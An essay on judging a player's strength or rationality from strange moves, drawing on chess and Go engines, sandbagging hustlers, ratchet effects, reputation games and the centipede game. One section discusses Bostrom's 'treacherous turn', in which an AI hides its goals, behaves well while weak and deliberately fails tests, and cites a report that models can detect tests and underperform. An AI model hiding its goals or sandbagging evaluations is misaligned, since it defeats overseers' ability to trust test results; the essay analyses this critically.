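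Comparing professionals' play before and after they could study a program can't show whether they improved through understanding or memory, since they can memorise the program's openings. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied about 750,000 moves by more than 1,200 professionals and found the greatest improvement early in the game. Either explanation fits this result, because the early game is where memorised moves help most and where players previously had the least to base their judgement on.

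In chess, the change began earlier and was more gradual. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes research on 125 years of professional tournaments, in which the share of moves matching Stockfish's choice rose steadily with players' year of birth. The share rose faster among players born after about 1980, who could practise against strong programs when young.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether experts could understand AlphaZero's ideas. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that affected its choice of move, discarded those common in human games, and kept those that a second program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then chose moves unaided in positions illustrating these patterns, saw AlphaZero's choices for the same positions, and tried new positions based on the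 same patterns. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. With four people and no comparison group, practice or luck could account for some of this. Still, the grandmasters got no verbal explanation, and if a few examples were enough to help them, AlphaZero's ideas can't have been entirely beyond human understanding.

### Playing a queen down

The odd moves described so far were meant to be good against any opponent. But at material odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, programs win with moves that an ordinary engine would rate as bad.

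Leela Chess Zero is a free engine built on AlphaZero's methods, and its developers have adapted versions of it for odds games. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to avoid a trade, even though this worsens its position. A player of Leela's strength would probably punish the retreat, but humans often don't. Grandmaster Sadler (2024) says in *GM David Navara* that keeping up the tension matters much more in odds games than playing the best moves, and that Leela must often give up more pawns to get winning chances.

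Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much this matters. Ordinary search examines the opponent's strongest-looking replies more and more often. Joshi changed the program to estimate how often the opponent would choose each reply, mistakes included, from a small number of trials, and to keep that estimate fixed for the rest of the search. The two versions each started without a queen against the same fixed opponent and won the following percentages of their games.

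| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
| 800 | 35.3 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 25.4 | 81.7 |

Beyond a certain depth, searching further makes ordinary search play worse, because it assumes a near-perfect opponent, against whom a player without a queen would lose anyway. Joshi's version keeps improving with depth because it searches for ways to beat a fallible opponent. According to Joshi, the change also added about 150 Elo points in online games against humans.

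Leela's results against strong humans have changed quickly. In March 2024, grandmaster David Navara beat Leela 7–3 when it started without a knight, after playing through more than 250 of its games to prepare. Later that year, Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reported 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses for a specially trained version against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9½–4½ when it started without a rook.

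*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes games of about three minutes a side in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Several grandmasters and nine international masters competed for a small prize. Only one player, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead of Leela, by 20 points to 14.

Humans do much better against Leela when they have time to think, as one would expect if many of its moves have refutations that take a while to find. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports Benjamin leading 4–3 after seven slow games at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 slow games at rook odds against players with an average rating of 2,166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its performance rating was 2,321, about 600 points below its level in three-minute games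 at the same odds. Even with the extra time, players beat it only when their accuracy was at least 97 per cent by Stockfish's measure.

An observer who judged Leela's moves by an ordinary engine's scores would therefore underrate it, and would prefer the version that wins less. Real loss wouldn't reveal Leela's skill either. Leela starts without its queen, in a position that is almost certainly lost, so its moves have a real loss of zero until the opponent makes a mistake.

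In the latest odds match in Go, however, the human won. Lantz, in *go lives*, describes three games in 2026 in which Shin Jinseo received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two.

### The odd moves that people forget

People remember move 37 because AlphaGo won. Had it lost, they would probably have gone on calling the move a mistake.

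SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* recounts that in the fourth game of the same match, Lee played a move that AlphaGo also rated at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly, and Lee won. Koreans still call his move 78 a divine move, although later analysis with stronger programs generally shows that a correct reply would have defeated it. Over the next twenty or so moves, AlphaGo made several that looked absurd to the commentators and were in fact bad. They looked at least as strange as move 37, which the same program had played less than a week earlier.

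Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Leela scored 40 points out of 44 against a grandmaster in very fast games, but made a plain blunder in one of them after thinking for less than a tenth of a second. Lichess estimated that Leela would have avoided the blunder if it had thought for a quarter of a second. A spectator who assumed that Leela had seen something deep would have been wrong.

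Lee himself underestimated AlphaGo before the match, but not because of strange moves. He studied the games it had won five months earlier against Fan Hui, the European champion, concluded that it played like a top amateur, and predicted that he would beat it easily. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* notes that AlphaGo's openings in those games looked familiar and used standard corner sequences. Lee may have judged that version fairly well, but AlphaGo had trained for five more months by the time he played it.

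### Strange or elegant?

People who follow chess and Go disagree about whether play looks stranger as it gets stronger. Those who think it does often cite speedruns, which are attempts to finish a video game as fast as possible. In many record runs, the character does things that look senseless to ordinary players, such as jumping backwards through walls. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives a reason to expect something similar in other settings. People break problems into subgoals because they can't plan all the way to the end. A player with far more computing power needs subgoals less, so an observer looking for them may find none.

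The other side points out that speedrunners practise thousands of times on an exact copy of the game, and that many of their tricks exploit programming errors, which chess doesn't have. Early chess programs did play ugly moves, but mostly because they evaluated positions badly and made up for it by calculating well. Modern engines evaluate positions much better, and grandmasters tend to find their play more natural.

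In *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, Cohen explains that when a deep search finds several moves equally good, current engines play the one that looked best in a shallower search, so their choice may still look normal. This tie-break makes them less likely in practice to play aimlessly, as a perfect player with no preference among equally good moves might.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that stronger chess play is also stranger. They studied a network that plays at grandmaster level, and tried to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, at successive stages of its processing. Detection was up to about 85 per cent accurate in the early stages and fell to 50 to 65 per cent in the late ones. But this compares stages within one network rather than weaker and stronger players. The late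 stages have to produce a move, and may drop information about the position that is no longer needed. The network can still play moves that any grandmaster would recognise.

The sources on openings give more support to the second camp, and the tablebases give more to the first. Human players have studied openings for centuries and now prepare them with engines, so few sound opening ideas still look absurd to an expert. The endings that produce 262-move wins hardly ever arise in games.

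### How rare are such moves?

Nobody seems to have counted the sound early moves that look like mistakes to experts, but published rates of agreement between humans and programs allow a rough estimate. Grandmasters play a strong engine's first choice a little more than half the time, and ordinary online players do so between a third and two-fifths of the time. Playing strength alone doesn't determine these rates. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested versions of Stockfish weak enough to get amateur results and found that they still didn't choose the moves amateurs choose.

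Suppose a grandmaster and an engine disagree on 45 per cent of moves. In most of these cases, the grandmaster also considered the engine's move, or it is one of several that are about equally good. If the grandmaster would call the engine's move a mistake in 2 to 10 per cent of the disagreements, such moves make up 0.9 to 4.5 per cent of the engine's play. Over ten early moves after the memorised opening, that is one such move in every two to eleven games. These results depend heavily on the range of 2 to 10 per cent, which is a guess.

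AlphaGo's match against Lee gives a rough check on how often experts take a strong player's moves for mistakes. AlphaGo placed about 100 stones in the first 40 moves of each of the five games combined. Counting only move 37 of game two, the rate was one per cent, rising to perhaps several per cent if the few other moves that commentators questioned are included.

Beginners make early moves that look like mistakes far more often than superhuman players do. If 20 per cent of a beginner's early moves look like mistakes and 2 per cent of a superhuman player's do, the likelihood ratio for such a move is ten to one in favour of a beginner. An observer who starts with even odds and can't tell whether the move is sound should therefore think the player ten times as likely to be a beginner as to be superhuman.

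## Looking weak or irrational on purpose

The ten-to-one ratio depends on players not trying to influence what the observer thinks. But a strong player who would benefit if others thought she was a beginner has a reason to play like one, which makes bad moves weaker evidence of a bad player.

In game theory, a player's type is a private characteristic, such as being strong or weak, that others have to infer. Game theorists say that the types pool when strong and weak players act alike, so that an observer cannot tell them apart by watching. A strong player has a reason to pool only if she gains more from being misjudged than she loses by playing badly.

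### The hustler

Vera plays chess for money against strangers in a park. She wins 90 per cent of the games she tries to win, and none are drawn. The first bet with each opponent is 10. An opponent who loses goes home, but one who wins may agree to a second game for 100.

If Vera tries to win the first game, she earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average, assuming the opponent then leaves. If she loses on purpose, she loses 10 but earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 on average from the second game, for a total of 70. Even if she also gets the second game whenever she loses the first by accident, she averages only 16 by trying to win the first. Blunders that lose her the first game can therefore be good decisions over the two games.

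Her opponent, Leo, can reason too. The park also has weak players, who lose 60 per cent of their games against him and always want a rematch. A second game for 100 earns Leo 20 on average against a weak player and costs him 80 against a strong one. If p is the share of strong players among those who have just lost to him, the second bet is worth

20(1 − p) − 80p = 20 − 100p

He should therefore accept only if at most 20 per cent of first-game losers are strong.

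Only 60 per cent of weak players lose the first game to Leo, so if every strong player throws it, a loss is evidence of strength, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or 5 to 3. For the odds that a losing player is strong to be at most 1 to 4, the odds before the game must be at most 3 to 20. Strong players can then make up at most 3 in 23 of all players, or about 13 per cent.

Suppose instead that 30 per cent of players are strong. If they all threw the first game, Leo would refuse every second bet and they would lose 10 for nothing. If none of them did, nearly all first-game losers would be weak, Leo would accept, and throwing the game would be profitable again. The two sides are in balance when strong players throw about 28 per cent of first games and opponents accept a quarter of the second bets. At that point a strong player earns 10 on average whether or not she throws the first game,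 so throwing it brings no extra profit unless strong players do it less often.

Hustling also depends on opponents who go home after losing. If fewer than 10 per cent of players were strong and they all played honestly, there would still be a more than four in five chance that someone who had just beaten Leo was weak, so Leo should stay for the bigger bet. Vera could then try to win both games and earn 88. When strong players are that rare, hustling makes sense only against people who read too much into one defeat.

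### Workers who hold back

Employees face a similar choice when their managers use past results to set future targets. In 1931, the sociologist Stanley Mathewson quoted a worker at a tyre factory that paid by the piece. When workers there raised their earnings to $12 a day, management immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that $7 a day was the most they could safely earn, and took care not to produce more.

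Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) models it with a worker who rents a food stall from a firm, first for one week and then for two. In the first week, a talented worker earns 35 by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing little. If the firm works out that she is talented, it raises the rent, and she earns 34 over the next two weeks instead of 70. She therefore earns 69 in total if she shows her talent and 92.5 if she hides it.

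When the firm can't tell who is talented, it keeps the rent low because less talented workers would refuse to pay more. In the example, the low rent earns the firm 30 from every worker, while the high rent earns 66 from only the talented third, an average of 22 per worker. If more than 30/66 of workers (about 45 per cent) were talented, the firm would earn more by charging everyone the high rent. Hiding talent would then fail, as hiding skill does for hustlers when a park has too many of them.

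Charness and colleagues then had people in France play the game for money, with a computer acting as the less talented workers. Talented workers produced little about 4 per cent of the time when there was only one week, and 61 per cent of the time when a second stage followed, but individuals differed sharply. Of the 14 talented workers, four never held back, while nine nearly always did once they had some practice.

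Competition almost stopped workers from hiding their talent. When two firms bid for each worker, talented workers never held back in 180 choices, since a worker whose firm raised the rent could move to the other firm. When two workers competed for each job, talented workers held back about 12 per cent of the time, since someone who might soon lose the job had little to gain from hiding talent.

*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) studies sales staff at Chile's largest drinks company. Some supervisors raised a salesperson's goals sharply after a good month, a practice known as ratcheting, while others hardly did. In 2016 the company replaced their judgement with a single formula, which was harsher than the old system for some staff and milder for others. Sales rose by 19 per cent on average for each standard deviation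 decrease in ratcheting.

The formula still penalised high sales. It set each month's goal by adding 25, 15 and 10 per cent of sales in the previous three months to 50 per cent of sales in the same month a year earlier. These weights add up to one, so each extra crate sold raised later goals by one crate in total. Salespeople's daily sales were 8.3 per cent lower once they had reached 80 to 90 per cent of the monthly goal than earlier on, and 27 per cent lower once they had passed 120 per cent. Commission stopped rising at 125 per cent of the goal, so that cap may partly explain the larger drop.

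*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* reports contrary evidence. In this study, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) randomly assigned warehouse workers to a bonus scheme in which fast work raised later targets. The workers slowed down by 0.1 per cent in one experiment, with 1,294 new employees, and by 1.0 per cent in another, with 1,447. A model of fully rational workers had predicted a slowdown of at least 5.5 per cent in the first experiment.

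Most of the workers seem to have missed the incentive. In a later online version of the task, only 19 per cent mentioned it when asked to describe the best strategy. With a simpler scheme, 44 per cent did, and the workers' effort came close to the model's prediction. The Chilean sales staff had years to learn how their goals changed, which may explain why they responded much more strongly.

In the online tasks, workers who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test held back more. A manager who judged ability by speed under such a scheme would therefore tend to underrate the more reflective workers.

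### The chain-store paradox

While a worker hides talent to keep her boss's demands low, a company may put on a costly show of aggression to keep rivals away. The economist Reinhard Selten studied this strategy in a game with a chain of shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters, the chain can either share the market, so that each earns 2, or start a price war, so that each earns 0.

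Fighting the first few rivals looks sensible. If three price wars scare off the other 17, the chain earns 85, compared with 40 if it shares every market.

Under backward induction, however, all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights. In the last town, there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain shares the market because sharing earns it 2 and fighting earns 0. The last rival can work this out and enters whatever happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore not deter that rival, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town.

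In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found this clash between game theory and plausible behaviour disturbing. He thought we would need a theory of limited rationality to explain what people do in such games.

### How a small doubt changes the game

David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found an explanation in which everyone is rational. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance, q, that the chain is a tough type that fights every rival whatever it costs. An ordinary chain can then gain by acting like a tough one.

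A rival that enters earns 0 if there is a price war and 2 if there isn't, while staying out earns 1, so it stays out if the chance of a price war is above one half. In the last town only a tough chain would fight, so the last rival stays out if q is above one half.

In the town before that, suppose q is well below one half. If an ordinary chain always fought, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the fight would be wasted. If an ordinary chain never fought, a single fight would prove that the chain was tough, so an ordinary chain would gain by starting one. It therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises q to exactly one half. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then 2q. The second-to-last rival stays out if 2q is above one half, so q only has to be above one quarter.

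Each earlier town halves this threshold again. With ten towns to go, it is 1 in 1,024, so if the rivals think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain is tough, the first 11 of the 20 rivals stay out. After that, rivals start to test the chain. An ordinary chain fights some of them but sooner or later gives way, and it never fights in the last town.

The four economists then applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). Two players, here called Rosa and Carl, know exactly how many rounds they will play. Each earns 1 in a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns *a* > 1 and the other earns *b* < 0. The sum *a* + *b* is less than 2, so taking turns to exploit each other is worse than cooperating. If Rosa and Carl are each certain that the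 other is rational, backward induction leads them to defect in every round.

But Carl thinks there is a small probability, δ, that Rosa can only play Tit for Tat, cooperating first and then copying his last move. Suppose Rosa is in fact rational.

1. If it becomes common knowledge that Rosa is rational, backward induction applies again. Both players defect for the rest of the game and earn 0.
2. Tit for Tat never defects just after Carl has cooperated. If Rosa does so, she gives herself away, so she earns at most a in that round and nothing afterwards.
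3. Carl can cooperate until Rosa defects, and then defect for good. With n rounds left and a probability q that she plays Tit for Tat, this earns him n if she does and no less than b if she doesn't, so at least qn + b on average. If he defected in the previous round, he must first put up with her retaliation, and the figure is q(n − 1) + 2b.
4. Rosa can play Tit for Tat herself. Her total then never falls more than a − b behind Carl's, because she answers his defections in kind. She can therefore count on at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
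5. When Carl has just cooperated, defecting earns Rosa at most a in total. Cooperating earns her at least b now and q(n − 2) + 3b − a later. Cooperating is therefore better whenever n is greater than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

Until the game reaches that point, the rational Rosa acts exactly like Tit for Tat, so Carl learns nothing from watching her and q stays at δ. Near the end, too few rounds remain for the imitation to be worthwhile, and she certainly defects in the last round.

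Carl might defect a few times earlier, but this costs him because Rosa retaliates. If k is the number of these early defections, Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds in which anyone defects is at most

(2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ + 2k

where k is less than (2a − 5b + 2δ)/(δm), and m is the smaller of 2 − a − b and 1. The length of the game doesn't appear in the bound. If a is 1.5, b is −1 and δ is 0.1, the first term is 72 and k is less than 82, so fewer than 236 rounds contain a defection. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both players therefore cooperate in more than 760. In a game of a million rounds, the limit is still 236.

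The bound is loose, and for a game of 100 rounds it guarantees nothing. Kreps and colleagues also prove a tighter result for equilibria where no other equilibrium is better for both players. In these, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds remain, which is 73 with the same numbers. Even this bound is loose. If Rosa were certain to play Tit for Tat, it would allow defections in the last ten rounds, but Carl would defect only in the last one.

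The disguise can work even after Carl has seen through it. If he knows that Rosa is rational but she isn't sure he knows, she keeps playing Tit for Tat to try to fool him. He then acts as if he were fooled, because he earns more that way.

However, not every kind of doubt has this effect. Suppose Carl suspects only that Rosa enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting him, while both know that he has no such preference. Then the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. If each has this suspicion about the other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. The result therefore depends on which irrational type the players suspect, and game theory alone can't determine which one that should be.

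Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in an experiment and found that it predicted people's behaviour well. But *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that players can also cooperate simply because they are very slightly unsure what each other knows about the number of rounds. An observer who sees two people cooperate early on therefore can't conclude that either is pretending to be a simpler type.

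### Threats from someone who seems irrational

A tough chain frightens rivals because it would start a price war even though the war would hurt the chain itself. The economist Thomas Schelling saw the same advantage in bargaining between countries. Suppose one country threatens war unless another gives up something worth 10, and the second country would lose 100 in a war. The second country should give in if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10 per cent chance of war. But if war would also be a disaster for the country making the threat, a rational leader wouldn't start one, so the threat isn't credible. A leader who seems irrational enough to start a war anyway may get what he wants without fighting.

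An article from Tufts University traces the idea back to Machiavelli, who thought it could sometimes be wise to pretend to be mad. Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, another Cold War strategist, studied it as a theory of bargaining. Richard Nixon reportedly called it the madman theory and hoped to use it to force North Vietnam to surrender. According to Fortune (2026), historians see episodes from Nixon's presidency as evidence that the theory has limited use.

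*Crazy like a Fox*, by the political scientist Roseanne McManus, was the first large statistical test of the theory. McManus used news reports to measure how strong a reputation for madness leaders had, and found that such a reputation made them worse at deterring challenges in general. In an article for the LSE (2017), she reported that one result, on whether opponents reciprocated in a dispute, supported the theory, but the others contradicted it.

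McManus's explanation, in a seminar also called *Crazy Like a Fox*, is that a reputation for madness makes threats more believable but promises of peace less believable. In the example above, giving in makes sense only if it lowers the chance of war by more than ten percentage points. A leader who would attack 30 per cent of the time if refused, and never if obeyed, gets his way. A leader who would attack 60 per cent of the time if refused and 55 per cent of the time if obeyed does not, although his threat is more credible. Schelling's argument therefore works best for a leader who seems irrational about one issue and reliable about everything else.

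These studies can't cleanly separate leaders who pretend to be mad from those who really are. As McManus points out, leaders who really are mad are likely to make strategic errors, so some of the poor results may come from bad decisions. A sane leader who pretended convincingly might do better, but a more convincing act would also be harder for researchers to detect.

### An AI that behaves well while it is weak

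The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI system could have reasons much like Vera's to hide what it is. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates with people while it is weak and turns against them once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

The simplest form of the argument assumes that the AI has goals its makers would object to, and that it knows they would change it or shut it down if they found out. It must also expect to become too strong for them to stop, care enough about what it could do then to wait, and be able to hide its goals in the meantime. If all this holds, behaving well early on is the rational choice, and the AI's behaviour looks the same as that of an AI that is sincerely well behaved.

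Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* sets out Bostrom's wider argument that the first superintelligent AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Bostrom also thinks that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most final goals would give an AI a reason to acquire resources that people need. He argues that testing an AI in a closed environment before releasing it might not reveal the danger, because a capable AI might behave well to pass the test, or hide its abilities and "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests".

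AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says the International AI Safety Report found that some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which could include underperforming when tested.

Danaher mainly objects that Bostrom's answer leads to absurd scepticism. If good behaviour never counts as evidence that an AI is safe, then a self-driving car or a quiz-playing computer may already be biding its time. He compares Bostrom to theologians who say that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. He also compares the argument to Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which nobody lets interfere with everyday life. But Danaher acknowledges that one could instead conclude that, if Bostrom is right about how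 well an AI could deceive us, we should be even more worried than Bostrom is, and perhaps stop AI research altogether.

The objection is too strong, because tests can provide evidence without proof. Suppose that before testing, an AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe in a way that tests would reveal, and a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe and able to hide it. Passing every test rules out the second possibility and raises the chance that the AI is safe to 90/92, or about 98 per cent. More tests of the same kind can't raise it further. For a self-driving car of 2015, the chance that it was capable of a long deception was tiny, so good behaviour could justify almost complete confidence. The limit may be much lower for an AI that can plan well and recognise a test, because it may have a reason to pretend, unlike the sun in Hume's example.

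Pretending to be weak also carries a risk that is easy to miss in Bostrom's argument. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, talented workers mostly stopped holding back when someone else might get their job. An AI that deliberately fails tests may similarly lose its place to a rival that passes them, and never reach the point at which it could act. Bostrom replies that an AI might accept being shut down if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals. That is possible, but the AI would have to predict what its makers will do next and care more about its goals than its own survival.

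## What to conclude when a player makes a move that reason forbids

Carl could make sense of Rosa's early cooperation because he already suspected that she might only be able to play Tit for Tat. Sometimes an observer has no such explanation, because their theory ruled the move out. Game theorists have debated what to conclude in such cases mostly through the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981.

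### The centipede game

Ann and Bob take turns. On each turn, the player either passes, which doubles the total on the table, or stops the game, in which case both collect their money.

| Turn | Who chooses | Ann gets if the game stops here | Bob gets if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | Ann | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Bob | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | Ann | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | Bob | 32 | 128 |
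| Nobody stops | | 256 | 64 |

Backward induction starts at turn 6, where Bob gets 128 by stopping and 64 by passing, so he stops. At turn 5, Ann therefore gets 64 by stopping and 32 by passing, so she stops too. The same reasoning applies at the earlier turns. Bob stops at turn 4 for 32 instead of 16, Ann stops at turn 3 for 16 instead of 8, and Bob stops at turn 2 for 8 instead of 4. Ann therefore stops at turn 1, where she gets 4 instead of 2 and Bob gets 1, although both would have had at least 64 if nobody had ever stopped.

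Now suppose Ann passes. If Bob stops at turn 2, he gets 8. If he passes, he gets 4 if Ann stops at turn 3, but if she passes again he can stop at turn 4 and get 32. If p is the chance that she passes again, passing earns him 4 + 28p on average, which is more than 8 when p is above one in seven. Because the payoffs grow regularly, this threshold is the same at every turn except the last, where passing always earns less than stopping.

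Bob's choice at turn 2 depends on how likely he thinks Ann is to pass again. In theory, Ann should stop at turn 1 because Bob would stop at turn 2, and Bob would stop there because he would expect a rational Ann to stop at turn 3. But Bob gets a turn only if Ann has passed, which in theory a rational player in her position never does. If Bob now doubts that she is rational, or suspects that she has something else in mind, he may well think she is likely to pass again. He should then pass himself, and if Ann foresaw this, she was right to pass. The argument for stopping at once therefore depends on what Bob would infer from a move that the argument rules out.

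### Aumann's theorem

The usual defence of backward induction assumes common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know this, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that, under this assumption, players who move in turn and see every earlier move will reach the backward-induction outcome.

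Aumann's assumption covered every turn, including turns the players know the game will never reach. Critics focused on this because it assumes Ann would choose sensibly at turn 3, even though she could only get there by doing something odd. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, then showed that a weaker condition is enough for the centipede game, namely that both players have common knowledge, at the start, that they will choose rationally at the turns they do reach.

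The proof works forward from earlier turns. Suppose the game could get past turn 1. Then there must be a last turn it could reach, say turn 4. At turn 3, Ann would know that Bob was about to stop and leave her with 8. She could take 16 by stopping first, so a rational Ann would stop at turn 3, and the game couldn't reach turn 4. The same reasoning applies to every other turn after turn 1, so the game must end at turn 1.

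The proof is valid, but when Ann passes, Bob can conclude only that its assumption was false, and it could have been false in many ways. Ann might be irrational, or rational but unsure whether Bob is, or sure that he is but unsure whether he thinks she is. To follow the backward induction all the way, she has to know that Bob knows that she knows that he knows that she knows that he would stop at turn 6. Aumann adds that "knowledge" here has to mean absolute certainty, and that even a belief with probability 1 isn't enough. Very few real pairs of players can meet this condition, so a pass is poor evidence that the player can't reason.

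### What the critics deny

In *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, Dekel and Gul sort the critics into two groups. Some, including Ken Binmore and Robert Stalnaker, think the standard models leave something out. Others, including Cristina Bicchieri, think common knowledge of rationality is a problematic or even inconsistent assumption in games like this.

Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that rational players wouldn't necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone had departed from them. His argument assumes that rationality alone doesn't determine what Bob should believe after a pass. A rational Bob could treat the pass as a fluke or as a clue to what Ann will do next, and his best reply depends on which he chooses. Binmore thought most people in the field had come to accept this point. He later softened his opposition to Aumann, accepting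 in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets "knowledge" suitably.

Philip Reny's objection, as Levitt, List and Sadoff explain in *Checkmate* (2009), is that even if both players start out with a common belief that everyone maximises their expected payoff, this belief can't survive a pass at turn 1. Play after that needn't follow backward induction, so passing can be rational. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden made a related argument. It assumes that players have beliefs about each other rather than knowledge, so they can be wrong. Ann can share the common belief and still see that passing would destroy it, so she can't predict Bob's reply by assuming that he would still hold it.

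Bicchieri thinks backward induction works in these games but that common knowledge interferes with it. Bob can't know at once that Ann is rational, that she knows everything he knows, and that she has just passed. In Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), the players need to know less. Suppose Bob knows enough to expect Ann to stop at turn 3, and Ann knows this, but Bob doesn't know she knows it. Then Ann will stop at turn 1. If she passed instead, Bob could explain it without contradiction by supposing that she had underestimated him, and he would still stop at turn 2.

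In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter found exactly how much the players in Aumann's framework need to know to play by backward induction. Each must know that the players will be rational at later turns, but needn't know that they were rational at earlier ones. So Bob may think that Ann's pass was foolish, provided he is certain that she will be rational from then on. But it is strange for him to be certain of this when he has just seen her make a foolish move.

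Stalnaker's diagnosis explains why the two sides could both have proofs. *Belief revision in games* (Stalnaker, 1998) argues that whether a choice is rational depends on the player's policy for revising his beliefs when surprised, as well as on his initial beliefs. This is easier to see in a game with different payoffs. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 2 if Ann stops at turn 1, 1 if Bob stops at turn 2, nothing if Ann stops at turn 3, and 3 if nobody stops. Backward induction has everyone pass, which is also the best result for both.

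But suppose Bob would interpret a pass at turn 1 as a sign that Ann is erratic and might well stop at turn 3. He would then stop at turn 2 to be sure of getting 1. If Ann knows this, she should stop at turn 1 and take 2. Neither player chose irrationally at any turn the game reached, and each was right about what the other would do. They still missed the best outcome because of how Bob would have interpreted a pass that Ann never made.

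Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about what "if Bob's turn were reached" means. Aumann changes Ann's move at turn 1 to a pass and keeps her later choices the same. Bob then has no reason to stop at turn 2, since Ann would have passed at turn 3. Stalnaker allows that if Ann had passed at turn 1, Bob might have had reason to expect different choices from her later. Aumann's theorem is true on Aumann's reading, and Stalnaker's is true on Stalnaker's. Stalnaker's reading is more useful for judging a player by her moves, because surprising moves do happen and the observer has to interpret them.

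### Three ways to read the same pass

In the original centipede game, Bob might treat Ann's pass as a slip, as evidence that she is an unusual type of player, or as part of a plan. Each interpretation, if he is confident in it, leads him to play differently.

| How Bob reads the pass | What he expects from Ann | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | She stops at turn 3 | Stops at turn 2 and gets 8 |
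| A type that always passes | She never stops | Passes until turn 6, then stops and gets 128 |
| A plan to wait for 64 | She stops at turn 5 | Passes once, then stops at turn 4 and gets 32 |

The idea of a slip comes from Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand approach, in which every player has a tiny chance of making any available move by mistake, and a mistake on one turn doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. Bob therefore learns nothing about Ann's future moves from her pass. As long as he thinks such mistakes happen less than once in seven turns, he should stop. This preserves backward induction, but if Ann passed at turns 1, 3 and 5, Bob would have to treat the passes as three unrelated accidents.

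Suppose instead that one first mover in 50 always passes, perhaps out of generosity, while the rest mean to stop but pass by mistake one time in 100. Of 5,000 first movers, 100 are habitual passers and 49 others pass by mistake. After a pass, the chance that Ann is a habitual passer is 100/149, or about 67 per cent, far above the one in seven that Bob needs. Even if only one first mover in 600 always passed, passing would be about as good for Bob as stopping. Habitual passers can be very rare and still be the best explanation of a pass, because mistakes are rare too.

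If Bob reasons like this, an ordinary Ann also has a reason to pass. According to a 1994 article in Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science, a clever opportunist would imitate an altruist at first, as Rosa imitated Tit for Tat, and take the money later.

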